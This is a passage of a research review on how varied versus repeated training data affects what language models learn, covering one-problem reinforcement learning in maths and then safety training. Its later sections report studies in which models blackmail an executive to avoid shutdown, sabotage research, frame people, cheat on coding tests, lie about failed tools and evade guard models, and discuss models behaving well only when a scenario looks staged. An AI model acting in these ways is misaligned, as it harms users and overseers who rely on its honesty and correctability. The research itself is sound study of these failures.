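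The string experiments also had a fixed training budget, so using more rules meant fewer strings for each. A model trained on few rules got plenty of practice at each one but still failed on new rules. The divisor task, however, had only one rule, and its test used new numbers from the same range. Repeating examples may help a model learn a task it otherwise struggles to learn, while training on different tasks encourages it to learn a method that also works on others.

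Once there are enough different tasks, more practice at each one no longer undermines the benefit of variety. Above the threshold in the regression experiments, training on more sequences for the same vectors made the model better at new vectors. Because those sequences contained new pairs, the result supports more practice at each task but doesn't show that exact repetition helps.

None of the repetition experiments gave every training example a misleading feature and then removed it in the test, so they don't show that repetition makes a model rely less on such features. Repetition alone had no such effect in the linear model or the biography experiments.

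Training on varied topics doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a useful method either. Ren and colleagues also trained their model on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game, in which the solver often checks its work and goes back to try something else. The model then scored 41.7% on competition maths, compared with 17.0% after training on varied maths problems whose solutions left out this reasoning. Weaker models gained less from worked solutions and tended to produce longer answers without reasoning better.

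The models in the reasoning experiments had already learned from large and varied collections of text. If fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities they gained from that text, a very small set of examples might be enough. Researchers have tested this with as little as one maths problem.

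## Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one maths problem. The model's developers had already trained it on a large amount of mathematics. The extra training raised its score on MATH500, a test of 500 other problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%. The average score on six maths tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

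Most of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. The scoring program looks for a final answer inside a marked box, and at first only 60% of the model's responses on MATH500 had one. The researchers therefore trained other copies of the model with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. These copies scored 65.0% on MATH500 and averaged 28.7% across six tests. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues attribute 8.6 of the 37.6 percentage points gained on MATH500, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on the average, to improvement beyond format.

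"Format" here covers more than putting an answer in a box. The researchers had another language model look for the right answer anywhere in each response. It found one in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% near the end of training, so the untrained model was not just solving problems and forgetting the box. Up to about 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching an answer. Learning to finish also explained part of the benefit of repetition in the experiments with worked solutions.

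### How one problem gives many different attempts

The scores above come from training on a geometry problem about a circle through three points. Training on another problem worked nearly as well (72.8% on MATH500 and 35.0% on average), and the researchers studied that problem more closely. In it, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. Given the pressure on one sail at one speed, the solver must find the speed that would produce a certain pressure on a larger sail. This requires working out the constant of proportionality, 1/256, and then taking the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7.

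The training repeats five steps.

1. The model writes eight separate attempts at the problem. It picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer on file, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
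4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new attempts.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failed one has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as a critical failure of this kind of training. The advantages are also all zero if all eight attempts succeed.

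The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts per copy, so each step used 1,024 attempts and 2,000 steps used about two million. The attempts varied even though the problem stayed the same. Of 128 attempts by the untrained model at the sail problem, 58% ended in 12.7, 6% in 12.8, and others in 4, 10.95 or 13. The recorded answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. At a success rate of 6%, about two in five groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is enough for training to start.

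Averaging over attempts strengthens whatever the successful ones have in common and the failed ones lack. A turn of phrase that is equally common in both is not consistently strengthened or weakened. Training on one problem therefore provides a kind of variety that training on one fixed text does not. But wind and a sail, though incidental, appear in every attempt, so comparing attempts cannot show that they are irrelevant.

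### Which problem, and how many

Wang and colleagues chose problems by first training the model on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. The sail problem ranked first and the circle problem thirteenth. Finding these two therefore required training on the whole collection, though many other problems also worked. The table gives each run's best MATH500 score, so some figures are slightly higher than those above.

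| Training data | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for format only | 65.6% |
| Wind on a sail | 74.0% |
| Circle through three points | 74.4% |
| Angles of a quadrilateral (ranked 1,201st) | 71.4% |
| Common divisors of two numbers | 70.6% |
| Limit of a sequence | 64.0% |
| A problem with a wrong answer on file | 54.0% |
| A problem too hard for the model | 45.0% |
| Sail and circle | 76.0% |
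| Sail and common divisors | 72.8% |
| The 16 highest-ranked problems | 71.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 75.2% |

When trained on the sequence problem, the model did no better than when rewarded for format alone. It did even worse when trained on either of the two problems for which it almost never earned a reward.

A useful problem also seems to need several steps of reasoning. The untrained model usually solved the sail problem correctly up to the cube root, so the researchers trained it on the cube root alone. Its average on the six tests reached only 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem and 28.7% for format. The earlier steps evidently helped, even though the model could already do them.

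Adding a second problem made little difference. The model scored two points higher when trained on the sail and circle problems than on the sail problem alone, but about one point lower when trained on the sail and common divisors problems. Training on 16 problems gave a lower score than either pair. None of these differences means much, because with 500 test questions chance alone can move a score by about four points either way, and the researchers used test scores to pick the best point in each training run.

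Training on more problems helped some other models, however. The next table shows average scores on the six tests after training on the sail problem alone, four problems, 16 problems or all 1,209.

| Model | Before | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (not specialised in maths) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
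| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | not reported | 19.8% |

The unspecialised Qwen model got about two thirds of the available gain from one problem and nearly all of it from 16. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned from long worked solutions, got less than half of its available gain from one problem. Its performance began to fall after about 100 steps of training on one problem, but it kept improving for longer with four or 16. The researchers had chosen the sail problem for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it may also suit these models less well.

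Later work supports the general finding but suggests limits. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) compares training sets of different sizes on two maths tests. All of them led to similar accuracy except a set of eight problems, so a very small set is not always enough. *ReSI-Math* (2026) says that one example only "sometimes" produces large gains. It also cites a study by Fu and colleagues of on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. In that study, training on a single question gave a large fraction of the gain from the full data.

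### Other branches of mathematics

Training on the circle problem improved scores in all seven branches that MATH500 covers. Much of the gain again came from format, but the model also outscored one trained for format alone by 3 to 13 percentage points in every branch. The largest difference was in elementary algebra, not geometry.

The topic of the training problem did not predict which questions it would help with most. The model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on a number-theory problem about pairs of integers, and 82.3% after training on a trigonometry-level problem. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn facts or techniques from its one problem, since those should have helped most on related questions.

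Training on the circle problem also raised accuracy on an easy set of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, and on a harder set from 30.2% to 33.4%. Training on all 1,209 maths problems lowered both scores. Wang and colleagues give no format-only result for these questions, so better formatting may explain the gains. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully selected problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology. The paper attributes part of a problem's value to the variety of disciplines and skills within it.

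### Improvement after the problem is solved

By step 100, the model was solving its training problem almost every time. Its average score on the six tests still rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem.

If every attempt succeeded, training would stop, because all the advantages would be zero. But a few attempts still failed, because the training objective included an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over more tokens and so makes attempts more varied. When one in eight attempts fails, the failed attempt's advantage is about −2.6, so rare mistakes have a large effect. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the known answer acts as a check while the model tries different ways of reasoning, because training penalises those that make it fail a problem it can already solve.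 Consistent with this, the model improved little after step 150 when they left out the entropy term.

After more than a million attempts, the model did overfit. Its solutions to the sail problem became a mixture of correct algebra and meaningless text in several languages. Yet its solutions to test problems were still readable, and it still scored 74.0% on MATH500. The strange behaviour seems to have been limited to the sail problem. The tests contained other problems, though, so they don't show whether the model would now answer 12.8 to a sail problem with different numbers.

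### Which part of the training mattered

The researchers trained the model on the sail problem and removed parts of the training objective one at a time. The reward for right answers alone brought the MATH500 score to 71.8%. Adding weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and a penalty for departing from the original model made little difference. With those two terms but no reward, the score was 39.0%. The small effect of weight decay distinguishes the result from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new cases. Grokking depends heavily on terms such as weight decay. Adding the entropy term to the full objective raised the score to 74.8%.

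The entropy term alone, with no reward, took the model to 63.4% within 20 steps. The model did not exceed the level reached with the format reward, and its answers became random with further training.

Changing the reference answer showed how much the model depended on this one detail. When trained with the more accurate answer, 12.7, it scored 73.4%, about the same as with 12.8. With a very large number that it never produced, it scored 64.4%, again about the same as training on format alone. With 4, a wrong answer that it could learn to give, it scored only 57.0%.

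A mistake in the only training example can therefore spread to other problems. A larger set gives some protection. When the researchers gave 60% of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, the score fell by only 1.8 points, to 71.8%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 67.8%, below the 72.8% from training on the sail problem alone. But these random errors aren't directly comparable to the single wrong answer, 4, which the researchers picked because the model could learn it. A random wrong answer that the model never gives earns no reward, so it does little harm.

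### Bringing out a skill the model already had

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason and that training brought this ability out. They write that "a single example provides almost no additional knowledge". Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved most of the sail problem and correctly answered the circle problem in 22% of attempts.

They also tested the models without training, by putting the sail problem in the prompt with a solution the model had written itself. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the six-test average from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem. Four examples from the model's developers did not help on average. One solution of a familiar kind in the prompt thus produced most of the improvement. The smaller model gained less from the prompt, reaching 25.5%, compared with 35.0% after training.

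*AGPO* (2026) summarises other studies that reached a similar view. According to these, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises the probability of correct solutions the original model could already produce, but does not keep producing new ones. Wang and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Yue and colleagues, who found that the original model does better than the trained one when given enough attempts at each problem. Training seems to make good solutions come up sooner but narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

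*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that strengthening existing skills can let a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the problem in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it solves it in about 60%. With 40 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 7,500 to one in eight. Someone who sampled a hundred attempts before and after the improvement would probably think the model had gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step most of the time.

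### Rewards that carry no information

Perhaps these Qwen models improve under almost any training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes 2025 work by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math models made large gains even when the rewards were random, depended only on format, or went to wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

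The review sets out three competing explanations. One is that clipping, which limits how much an update can change the probability of a response, may amplify what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing the variety of a model's outputs. But other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal, and think the strength of the original model matters more.

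The remaining explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

These findings weaken the one-problem result but don't fully explain it. When the problem was labelled with an absurd answer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could never earn a reward, and it did no better than with format training. Using the right answer therefore added about ten points on MATH500. But if the model had memorised some of the test, the reward could also have improved its recall of those answers.

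The 2025 AIME, a maths competition, is a cleaner test because it took place after the Qwen2.5-Math models came out. Training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's score there from 4.6% to 7.1%, which is less than one extra question out of 30. The larger model's score rose from 6.7% to 10.8%, and to 14.6% with all 1,209 problems. With so few questions, these results can't settle whether training on one problem works as well as training on many.

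There is little to explain for Llama, whose six-test average was 19.0% after training on the sail problem and 19.5% after ten steps with the entropy term and no reward.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by removing the maths problem as well. The researchers gave a version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a problem and show its reasoning, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded its attempts by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided the prompt included the instruction. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so such gains are not unique to Qwen. A model's score can therefore improve greatly without training on any maths problem or any information about which answers are right.

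### Whether one problem can teach something new

Before the last stage of training, which used only the sail problem, the model had been trained on many kinds of mathematics. This presumably taught it to set up equations whatever they describe, so it did not have to learn from one problem that wind and sails are irrelevant. A model trained from scratch on one string-replacement rule has no such background.

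The training is also limited in what it can add, because a reward for the final answer can only select among attempts that the model makes. If the sail problem had depended on a newly invented operation that the problem didn't define, the model would almost never have reached the answer, and it would have learned nothing from groups of eight failed attempts. The problem that was too hard came close to this case, and training on it gave one of the smallest gains.

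Even if a problem defines an invented operation, training on that problem alone might not teach the model when to use it. Testing this would require new problems in which the invented operation and a familiar one give different answers. MATH500 measures how well a model uses mathematics that was already widespread in its training data, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model had learned when to use the invented operation.

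## Varied data in safety training

AI developers train language models not to deceive, sabotage or otherwise harm people. Training can't cover every situation in which a model might do harm, so developers rely on good behaviour carrying over to situations that look different from the training examples.

Safety training did not carry over reliably to new settings in the Claude 4 models made by Anthropic, an AI company. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user. The models misbehaved in tests that gave them tools, such as the ability to send emails, and let them act on their own. In one fictional scenario, a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the man in charge is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to expose him.

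*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to this gap in the training data. The lack of tools was an incidental feature of nearly every example, like the coin's position at the end of every CoinRun level, so the examples could hardly teach the models that the same standards apply when they have tools. The name "Claude" may have been another such feature. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a different name.

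### Better answers or more varied examples

The Anthropic team first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. In each one, the model has a strong goal and a chance to reach it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers had a model respond to these scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested how often the fine-tuned model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

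The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the model resisting the same sort of temptation. The researchers then had the model write better answers to the same kind of scenario by adding instructions to its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the old ones often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set of new answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

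They also built a training set of conversations that looked much less like the tests. In each conversation, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The model has no tools and no decision of its own to make.

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests with better-reasoned answers, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
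| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations without the step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice conversations without the step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

Training on the advice conversations matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

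The last row of the table suggests that this came from the quality of the answers rather than the variety of the data. To make the advice data, Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, training on advice conversations was barely better than no extra training, and worse than training on the test-like scenarios, even with their plainer answers.

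The two kinds of scenario also differed in how their answers were produced. The best answers to the test-like scenarios came from added instructions, while the advice answers went through the rewriting step as well. So the advice data may have been more efficient because of the situations it covered, because its answers were better, or both.

A well-reasoned answer could help for much the same reason that detailed questions helped people who compared two stories. A model could learn many lessons from a transcript in which it just continues its work, including that it should ignore emails about affairs. An answer that explains why blackmail would be wrong states the feature the examples are meant to share.

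### Adding tools that the model does not need

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in a separate reinforcement learning experiment. The original training environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool descriptions to some environments and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Some of the new prompts described circumstances meant to justify the harmful request. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

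The model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests when its training included these altered environments. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but the section reporting the results calls the improvement "small but significant". The more cautious wording is the better guide to how much the added variety helped.

Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The tests also used tools and detailed system prompts, so adding these to the training environments made them more like the tests as well as more varied. Adding the same tools and the same long system prompt to every environment might have helped just as much. Some of the new system prompts also made it harder to recognise that the model should refuse, which could have made the training more demanding. To separate these explanations, researchers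 would need to compare varied and fixed additions of the same length and difficulty.

Anthropic developed the models, the training data and the tests, so independent replication would make the results more convincing. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers' models may respond differently, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

A low rate of misbehavior on a test can be misleading if the model was trained on near copies of that test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

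### What a narrow safety classifier misses

Developers also use guard models, which flag conversations that seem unsafe. The training data for commercial guard models covers so many kinds of failure that researchers struggle to find one it doesn't include. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard model on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe.

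They then tested these guard models on seven kinds of failure left out of the training set, including flattering users at the expense of the truth, writing insecure code, and lying about whether a tool had worked. In the main comparison, a guard model caught only 39% of these failures on average, at a setting that raised few false alarms on ordinary safe conversations.

Their example of a lie about a tool shows how this can happen. In the training conversations, every tool use succeeds and is labeled "safe". In a test conversation, a tool fails and the assistant tells the user it worked. The guard model has apparently learned that conversations involving tools are safe, so it does not flag the lie. Adding failed tool uses to the training data, some reported honestly and others not, would make honesty the feature that distinguishes safe from unsafe.

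Feng and colleagues added a detector that flags conversations unlike those in the training data, rather than trying to anticipate every gap in that data. The detector raised the average share of failures caught to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

The seven failures differ in more than topic. Some involve unfamiliar requests, while others pair a familiar request with an unfamiliar kind of bad answer. To catch flattery, for example, a guard model must learn that a friendly answer with no dangerous content can still be harmful. Training it on dangerous requests about more topics would do little to teach it that.

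### From health advice to computer code

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations also improves behaviour elsewhere. They generated conversations that combine 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Conversations about truthfulness might involve a false medical citation in one domain and missing laboratory data in another.

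They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared this model with one trained for the same amount on only the usual data. The altered model did better on 44 of 53 tests built separately by other researchers or teams, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

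These conversations varied in trait and domain, but the researchers also trained a model with conversations about health alone. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one test, models get coding tasks they can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model's score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

Broad improvement therefore did not require training in several domains. It is unclear whether such training gives a larger improvement, because the results of 44 out of 53 and 17 out of 19 come from different sets of tests. Conversations within the health domain can also vary a great deal. A model might have to correct its own mistake in one and warn a user about stopping a medicine in another.

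In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from all 12 domains but rewarded the model for being helpful and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the intended traits improved its results on seven. Varied conversations had no measurable benefit unless the reward targeted the behaviour the researchers wanted to carry over.

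Some of the improvement may come from more frequent refusals. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with the usual training. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model trained on all the domains still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at cases that neither model refused.

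The tests may also have been less different from the training than they appear. A coding test and a medical conversation have little in common on the surface, but both can reward admitting failure. Jagadeesh and colleagues treat this as part of their hypothesis that a small number of general tendencies affect behaviour in many settings. On that view, health training helps with code because good behaviour in both includes honesty.

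### Stories about well-behaved machines

Developers can also try to change what a model expects of AI systems before it learns to act as an assistant. Internet text includes many stories in which an AI turns against people, and a model might take these as a guide to its own behaviour. Developers can use midtraining, a stage between the original training on general text and later training on conversations and tasks, to add documents about AI systems that behave well.

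OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose to behave well. Another was trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems choose to behave badly, and the third was trained on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

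The documents, which came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film plots. Their effect depended on how closely the tests resembled them:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the copy that had read about bad behaviour did worst. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a textbook.
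- In conversations, the copies that had read about good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither.
- When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The result for conversations is odd if a model simply imitates the AI systems it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of AI alignment more prominent. Later training may then have used that shared subject, even though the AI systems in the two sets made different choices.

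Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained on documents about Claude's constitution combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

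The two experiments differed in two ways that could matter. Anthropic's documents gave a much fuller picture of one character, and its later training targeted harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training consisted of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Anthropic's documents also gave reasons for the AI's choices, but so did OpenAI's, so that alone can't explain the difference in results. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, though Anthropic's researchers saw benefits from far smaller sets of stories.

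Varying the form of the documents did not ensure that a model would act on what they taught. All the OpenAI documents described or discussed an AI's choice, and none required the model to make one while using tools. The advice conversations didn't require this either, but training on them transferred well, so the difference between discussing a choice and making one can't be the whole explanation.

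### When varied examples share something bad

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first found it after training models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad advice about medicine, money, careers and cars.

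Several thousand pieces of bad career advice differ in almost everything except their topic and their badness. They fit a narrow rule ("give bad career advice") and a broader one ("give bad advice") equally well. Because the details of each question differ, gradient descent can reinforce what the answers share, which here is harmful advice. Variety has this effect whether or not the developer wants the model to learn the shared feature.

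Changing what the examples share can change the outcome even when most of the text stays the same. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts said the code was for educational purposes. Writing flawed code for a lesson is helpful, so those examples no longer have harm to the user in common.

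Paulo and colleagues tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time to 44 questions, most of them on other subjects. To estimate each example's influence, they scored how closely its gradient matched the change to the parameters that would make harmful answers to the test questions more likely.

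They checked these scores by removing examples and retraining. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, apparently because those examples had been diluting the effect of the others.

Training on a random 5% of the set, about 295 examples seen once each, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. The researchers also trained models on only 1% of the examples, about 59, repeating them to match the number of updates in full training. Training on the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while training on the least influential 1% produced very little.

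Training on a hundredth as many distinct examples can therefore preserve most of the effect if the examples are well chosen and the amount of training stays the same. Averaging gradients over many examples can make a shared direction stand out, and so can choosing examples whose gradients point strongly in that direction. However, the examples here were selected using the test questions, so someone who did not know what to look for could not have chosen them in the same way.

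The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the ranking. The rankings also differed between models, and for career and education advice, those from two models were sometimes negatively correlated. An example's influence varies because its gradient depends on what the model has already learned.

### How much the format matters

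If a model had learned simply to be harmful, it should give harmful answers about equally often to all sorts of prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it doesn't. They took 822 prompts from real users and measured how much each resembled the harmful training examples, using the original model's internal state before fine-tuning. The distance of a prompt from the training set was

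distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *m*)

where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, *m* is the average of these lists over the training prompts, and cos is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training set drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training sets, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers grouped similar prompts and reported the correlation at the layer of each model where it was strongest, so the figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt.

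Researchers also rewrote training sets in a different format while keeping the content. For example, a training set might contain bad advice in prose about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, or code that applies the same bad rule. The same content produced more misalignment as advice than as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

Most of the test questions were also requests for advice or opinions. The training examples were all code, so they shared that format incidentally, and the harmful behaviour seems to depend partly on it. Training on the same harmful content in several formats would presumably make the behaviour spread further, but Li and colleagues did not report that experiment.

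These results count against the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona it learned from its original training text. When unmodified models were instructed to be evil, their harmful answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training examples. A shared persona may still explain why the behaviour spreads beyond its original subject, but not why it spreads so unevenly.

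Factors other than shared harm also matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more general misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular answers caused some. Fine-tuning may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training whatever the new examples contain.

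The same researchers found that broad misalignment generally increased as a model learned its narrow examples better. They varied the learning-rate schedule, but no schedule produced a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. A rule of giving bad advice only about finance would fit the training data, but the models did not learn that rule in these runs.

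### When safe answers are also longer

Accidental features of the training data can also affect attempts to reverse misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions. The model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples. More surprisingly, it stayed well behaved when they trained it on the risky advice again.

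However, the safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones. When the researchers gave both sets similar lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after it had recovered. Safety and length had always gone together in the original data, so the apparent resistance to misalignment partly reflected the difference in length. The study used one model and mainly one set of questions, but any comparison of good and bad examples could have the same problem.

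Varied training in good behaviour might offer better protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their multi-domain model on bad medical advice and compared it with a model from before reinforcement learning. On questions about the models' goals and values, the multi-domain model's score fell by 7 percentage points and the other's by 46. But because the comparison model had none of the reinforcement learning, that training in general could explain the difference, rather than its varied examples of good behaviour.

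### Learning to recognise a test

A natural response to these failures is to broaden safety training. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to evade human control or decide what its goals should be, yet bad behaviour could do the most harm in those decisions. A developer could generate scenarios about them and vary the setting, length and wording. The new decisions would teach the model what to do in cases that ordinary use does not cover, and the variation in settings would help keep what it learns from depending on any one setting.

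Training scenarios about high-stakes decisions tend to look invented. For example, a model may receive an email announcing its shutdown alongside proof of an affair, with a tool conveniently available and no other way to avoid the shutdown. If every example is like this, they all share the incidental feature of looking like a test. The model could then learn either to behave well in general or to behave well only when a situation seems staged, since both rules fit the training data.

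Adding more invented scenarios, even on varied subjects, would not stop a model from relying on their artificiality. It could make the problem worse, because when settings and plots differ, artificiality is one of the few features the examples share. A model that relied on this feature would be dangerous only in situations it took to be real, where safe behavior matters most.

At least some training examples would have to be indistinguishable from real use to exclude the narrower rule. The advice conversations come closer to this than the blackmail scenarios, since people ask for help with ethical problems. Adding unused tools and varying the system prompts could also make training environments look less alike, but nobody has shown that this makes a model less likely to recognise a test.

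Testing has the same problem. OpenAI notes that documents about AI alignment could improve scores by making a model more aware that it is being tested, and its midtraining experiment did not control for this. Jagadeesh and colleagues could partly check for this because 16 of their 53 tests used material from real conversations with users. The multi-domain model did better on 14 of those 16, so its improvement was not limited to invented situations.

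The average gain on those 16 tests was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 over all 53. Some of that gap could come from the model recognizing that it was being tested, but the tests also differed in subject and difficulty. A more direct check would compare how the model behaves when it faces the same decision in a realistic setting and in an obviously staged one.
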